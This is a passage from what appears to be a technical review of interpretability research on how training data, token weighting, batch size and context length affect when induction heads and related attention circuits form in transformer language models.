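The method uses influence functions, which estimate how a quantity would change if one training sample counted slightly more. Let $f$ be the amount by which a head raises the logits of the right tokens on repeated random sequences, and let $\mathcal{L}(z)$ be the model's loss on sample $z$. The influence of $z$ on the head is

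$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\,T} H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$$

The gradients cover only the head's own weights, and the matrix $H$ corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A sample has a high influence if the weight change that lowers its loss also makes the head a better induction head. The formula leaves out indirect effects. For example, a sample may improve a previous-token head and so help the induction head that uses its output.

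For the smallest model, the researchers scored about a million text samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999, when its main induction head forms. They then retrained the model, removing the gradients of the 100,000 most influential samples in one run and inserting extra copies of those samples at step 900 in another. They used the same approach for the other model sizes.

Removing influential samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or adding random samples had almost no effect. The heads' final scores were similar whether the influential samples had been removed or duplicated, so these samples mainly affected when the heads formed. HAPAX had a lasting effect, probably because it removed the reward for copying in every text throughout training, whereas the deletion runs removed at most about a tenth of the samples in the chosen period and left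 the repeated pairs in all the others. In one run, the induction score even rose noticeably when a random 95% of the samples in the period were left out.

The influential samples were highly repetitive, and included XML, LaTeX, program code, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Samples chosen for one induction head also affected the others. The researchers had another language model write programs that generate text with similar patterns. Adding this text to the training data raised induction scores by 10 to 16% at the end of the measured period in all four model sizes. The training signal for induction heads therefore comes more from a text's structure than from its meaning.

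#### Two different meanings of in-context learning

The in-context learning score also worsened when the researchers removed influential samples and improved when they added more of them. However, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* measures in-context learning on Wikipedia articles, as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50 tokens. This is a variant of the token-loss difference with the sign reversed, and the experiment included no few-shot tasks.

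The two studies therefore measured different abilities, but their results agree where their measures overlap. HAPAX also lowered the token-loss difference when it suppressed induction heads, and neither study found that this suppression prevents a model from learning abstractive tasks.

Even for the token-loss difference, the evidence doesn't separate the effect of the induction heads from that of other components. Any form of copying lowers the loss on repetitive text, so removing such text from the training data could weaken induction heads and, separately, any other component that helps the model repeat earlier text. The heads and the score would then change together because they share a cause in the data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* acknowledges that such hidden causes are possible. Ablating the induction heads at checkpoints of the altered runs would show how much of the change in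 the score is due to them.

### Patterning: choosing the weight of each token

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed how much individual tokens count in training instead of removing whole samples. They used the two-layer attention-only model with 3 million parameters in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages of development.

Their method rests on a quantity called susceptibility, which links one head to one token in its context. Suppose that a researcher varies the weights of a single head around their trained values, $w^*$, preferring settings with a low loss, and keeps the rest of the model fixed. For each setting $w$, the researcher records the model's average loss $L(w)$ and its loss on the chosen token, $\ell(w)$. The susceptibility is

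$$\chi = -\,\text{Cov}\big[\,L(w) - L(w^*),\;\; \ell(w) - L(w)\,\big]$$

If the token's loss always changes by exactly as much as the average loss, the second term is constant and the susceptibility is zero. A large positive or negative value means that the token's loss responds to changes in this head differently from the average loss.

The same number predicts the effect of a small change in the data. Up to a constant factor, it gives the rate at which the head's freedom to vary without raising the loss would change if the token carried slightly more weight in training. With 16 heads and many tokens, the susceptibilities form a large matrix, written $\chi$ from here on. To achieve a desired change $d\mu$ in the heads, Wang and Murfet invert the relation:

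$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu$$

Here $dh$ is the change in the token weights, and $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\chi$, which gives the smallest change that comes closest to the target.

In practice, Wang and Murfet needed only one pattern in this matrix, its second principal component, which links the induction circuit to tokens that complete a repeated pair. In a scientific abstract, for example, it picks out the parts of a rare term such as "cytosolic phospholipase" from the term's second appearance on. Each token gets a score $s$ on this component, and strongly negative scores indicate induction. In the loss, they gave tokens with $s$ below −2 a weight of $a$, tokens with $s$ above 0 a weight of 1, and tokens between them an intermediate weight. With $a = 4$, a token with a score of −1 gets a weight of 2.5.

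They trained four models for each of four values of $a$:

| Weight $a$ of the strongest induction tokens | Induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed |
| 1 (normal) | Usually one, sometimes two |
| 2 | Formed earlier and became stronger |
| 4 | Formed earlier and became stronger, often three heads |

Reweighting the data can therefore speed up, delay or almost prevent the formation of an induction circuit. Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, even though they also help a model that doesn't do induction, possibly because a working induction head passes part of its gradient back to the previous-token head whose output it reads. If so, the two types of head depend on each other during training.

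But setting $a = 0$ also changed how the heads responded to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets, and these models had the highest loss on ordinary text. The weaker previous-token heads could be a side effect of that. None of the four weightings was applied to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens, so the experiment has no equivalent of the random control used for HAPAX.

Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. The HAPAX rule needs only a search for repeated pairs and may select many of the same tokens. But Wang and Murfet's method is more general because it doesn't require knowing in advance which tokens matter to a circuit.

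They also applied it to transformers that classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. A model could classify the training strings correctly either by checking the nesting or by just counting whether there are as many opening as closing brackets. Strings with equal counts but wrong nesting show which rule a model has learned. Models trained on the original data got 31% of these strings right on average. Adding strings that are *almost* nested reduced this to 0.4%, because all 100 retrained models learned to count. Adding strings with almost equal counts raised it to 50%, as intended. The theory predicted that these strings would make the counting solution more complex, as measured by the local learning coefficient, but they made the nesting solution simpler instead. The theory assumes very small changes to the data, so its explanation of a large change can be wrong even when it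 predicts the direction correctly.

### Batch size, context length and repeated pairs

These interventions change which tokens a model learns from. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026) examined more ordinary conditions. They varied the batch size $B$ (sequences per update) and the context size $C$ (tokens per sequence), mainly in a two-layer GPT-2 with 50 million parameters trained on a billion tokens of web text.

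They fitted a formula for the number of updates after which prefix-matching scores begin to rise:

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

Each update uses $BC$ tokens, so the number of training tokens at that point is

$$N = U B C = T\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives about 390 updates, or 820 million tokens. With larger batches, induction heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens. Token counts for the phase change, such as the 2.5 to 5 billion that Olsson and colleagues reported, are comparable only between runs with similar settings. The formula also gives the start of the rise, whereas other studies often report when the heads are already strong.

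The predictions matched the observed token counts closely (a correlation of 0.986) in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size added no significant information. Tigges and colleagues likewise observed that heads form no sooner in larger Pythia models. Very small models may be an exception. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, the main induction head was well developed by about step 800 in the 160-million-parameter model, but only by about step 2,000 in the 14-million-parameter one.

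The effect of context size appears to contradict the theory of Muşat and colleagues, in which induction heads take more training steps to form when the context is longer. In their task, the model answers only one question per sequence, so extra context only adds distractors. In ordinary text, the model makes a prediction at every position, and a longer context contains more repeated pairs. These advantages could easily outweigh the added difficulty of finding the right position.

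Aoyama and colleagues distinguish when a score starts to rise from how steeply it rises. Batch size affected only when the rise started. Shorter contexts delayed the rise and made it less steep, and induction heads didn't form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

They suspected that short contexts have this effect on the slope because such contexts contain fewer repeated pairs. To test this, they kept the batch and context sizes fixed and selected texts so that between 30% and 100% of the sequences contained a repeated pair. At 30%, no induction heads emerged. Above that, more repetition made the rise steeper but didn't significantly change its starting point. Repetition may still affect the starting point, because the test covered only seven settings and the correlation was −0.64, which would be substantial if it were real. After further experiments, including some with artificial text,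 they concluded that whether induction heads form depends largely on how often pairs repeat and how reliable the repetition is.

In both *Mechanistic Data Attribution* and *Patterning*, repetitive samples made induction heads reach a high score sooner. The rise could have begun earlier or been steeper, and measuring its start and slope separately could help show which.

### Successor heads and name-movers

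The studies of HAPAX, influential samples, token weights and batch settings all focused on induction heads and the previous-token heads whose output they use. None of them tried to suppress the formation of successor heads or name-mover heads. The evidence on how those heads form in language models still comes from when they appear during training and from the circuits of trained models.

In "next item", one of the 34 abstractive tasks, the model has to continue a series by one step. The HAPAX model got 26.7% right and the normal model 12.4%. A model can therefore learn to step through a series without the usual set of strong induction heads. Şahin and colleagues didn't report successor scores, so it isn't clear whether either model relied on successor heads.

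A more direct test would be to exclude from the loss any token that continues a familiar series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". If successor heads then failed to form, researchers could check whether the model still learned the greater-than task at the usual point in training.

For name-movers, the existing HAPAX models may be enough. In the sentence about John and Mary, the pair "to Mary" hasn't occurred before, so HAPAX would keep the answer, "Mary", in the loss. HAPAX suppresses copying by induction heads but still rewards the kind that name-movers do.

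The HAPAX models could therefore show whether the name-copying circuit needs strong induction heads to form. In GPT-2 small, induction heads and duplicate-token heads both pass the position of the first "John" to the S-inhibition heads. If a HAPAX model learned to name Mary as early as a normal model, duplicate-token heads or the few remaining matching heads could probably supply that position instead. If it learned the task much later, that would be the first evidence from training that the name-copying circuit in a language model needs induction heads to form.
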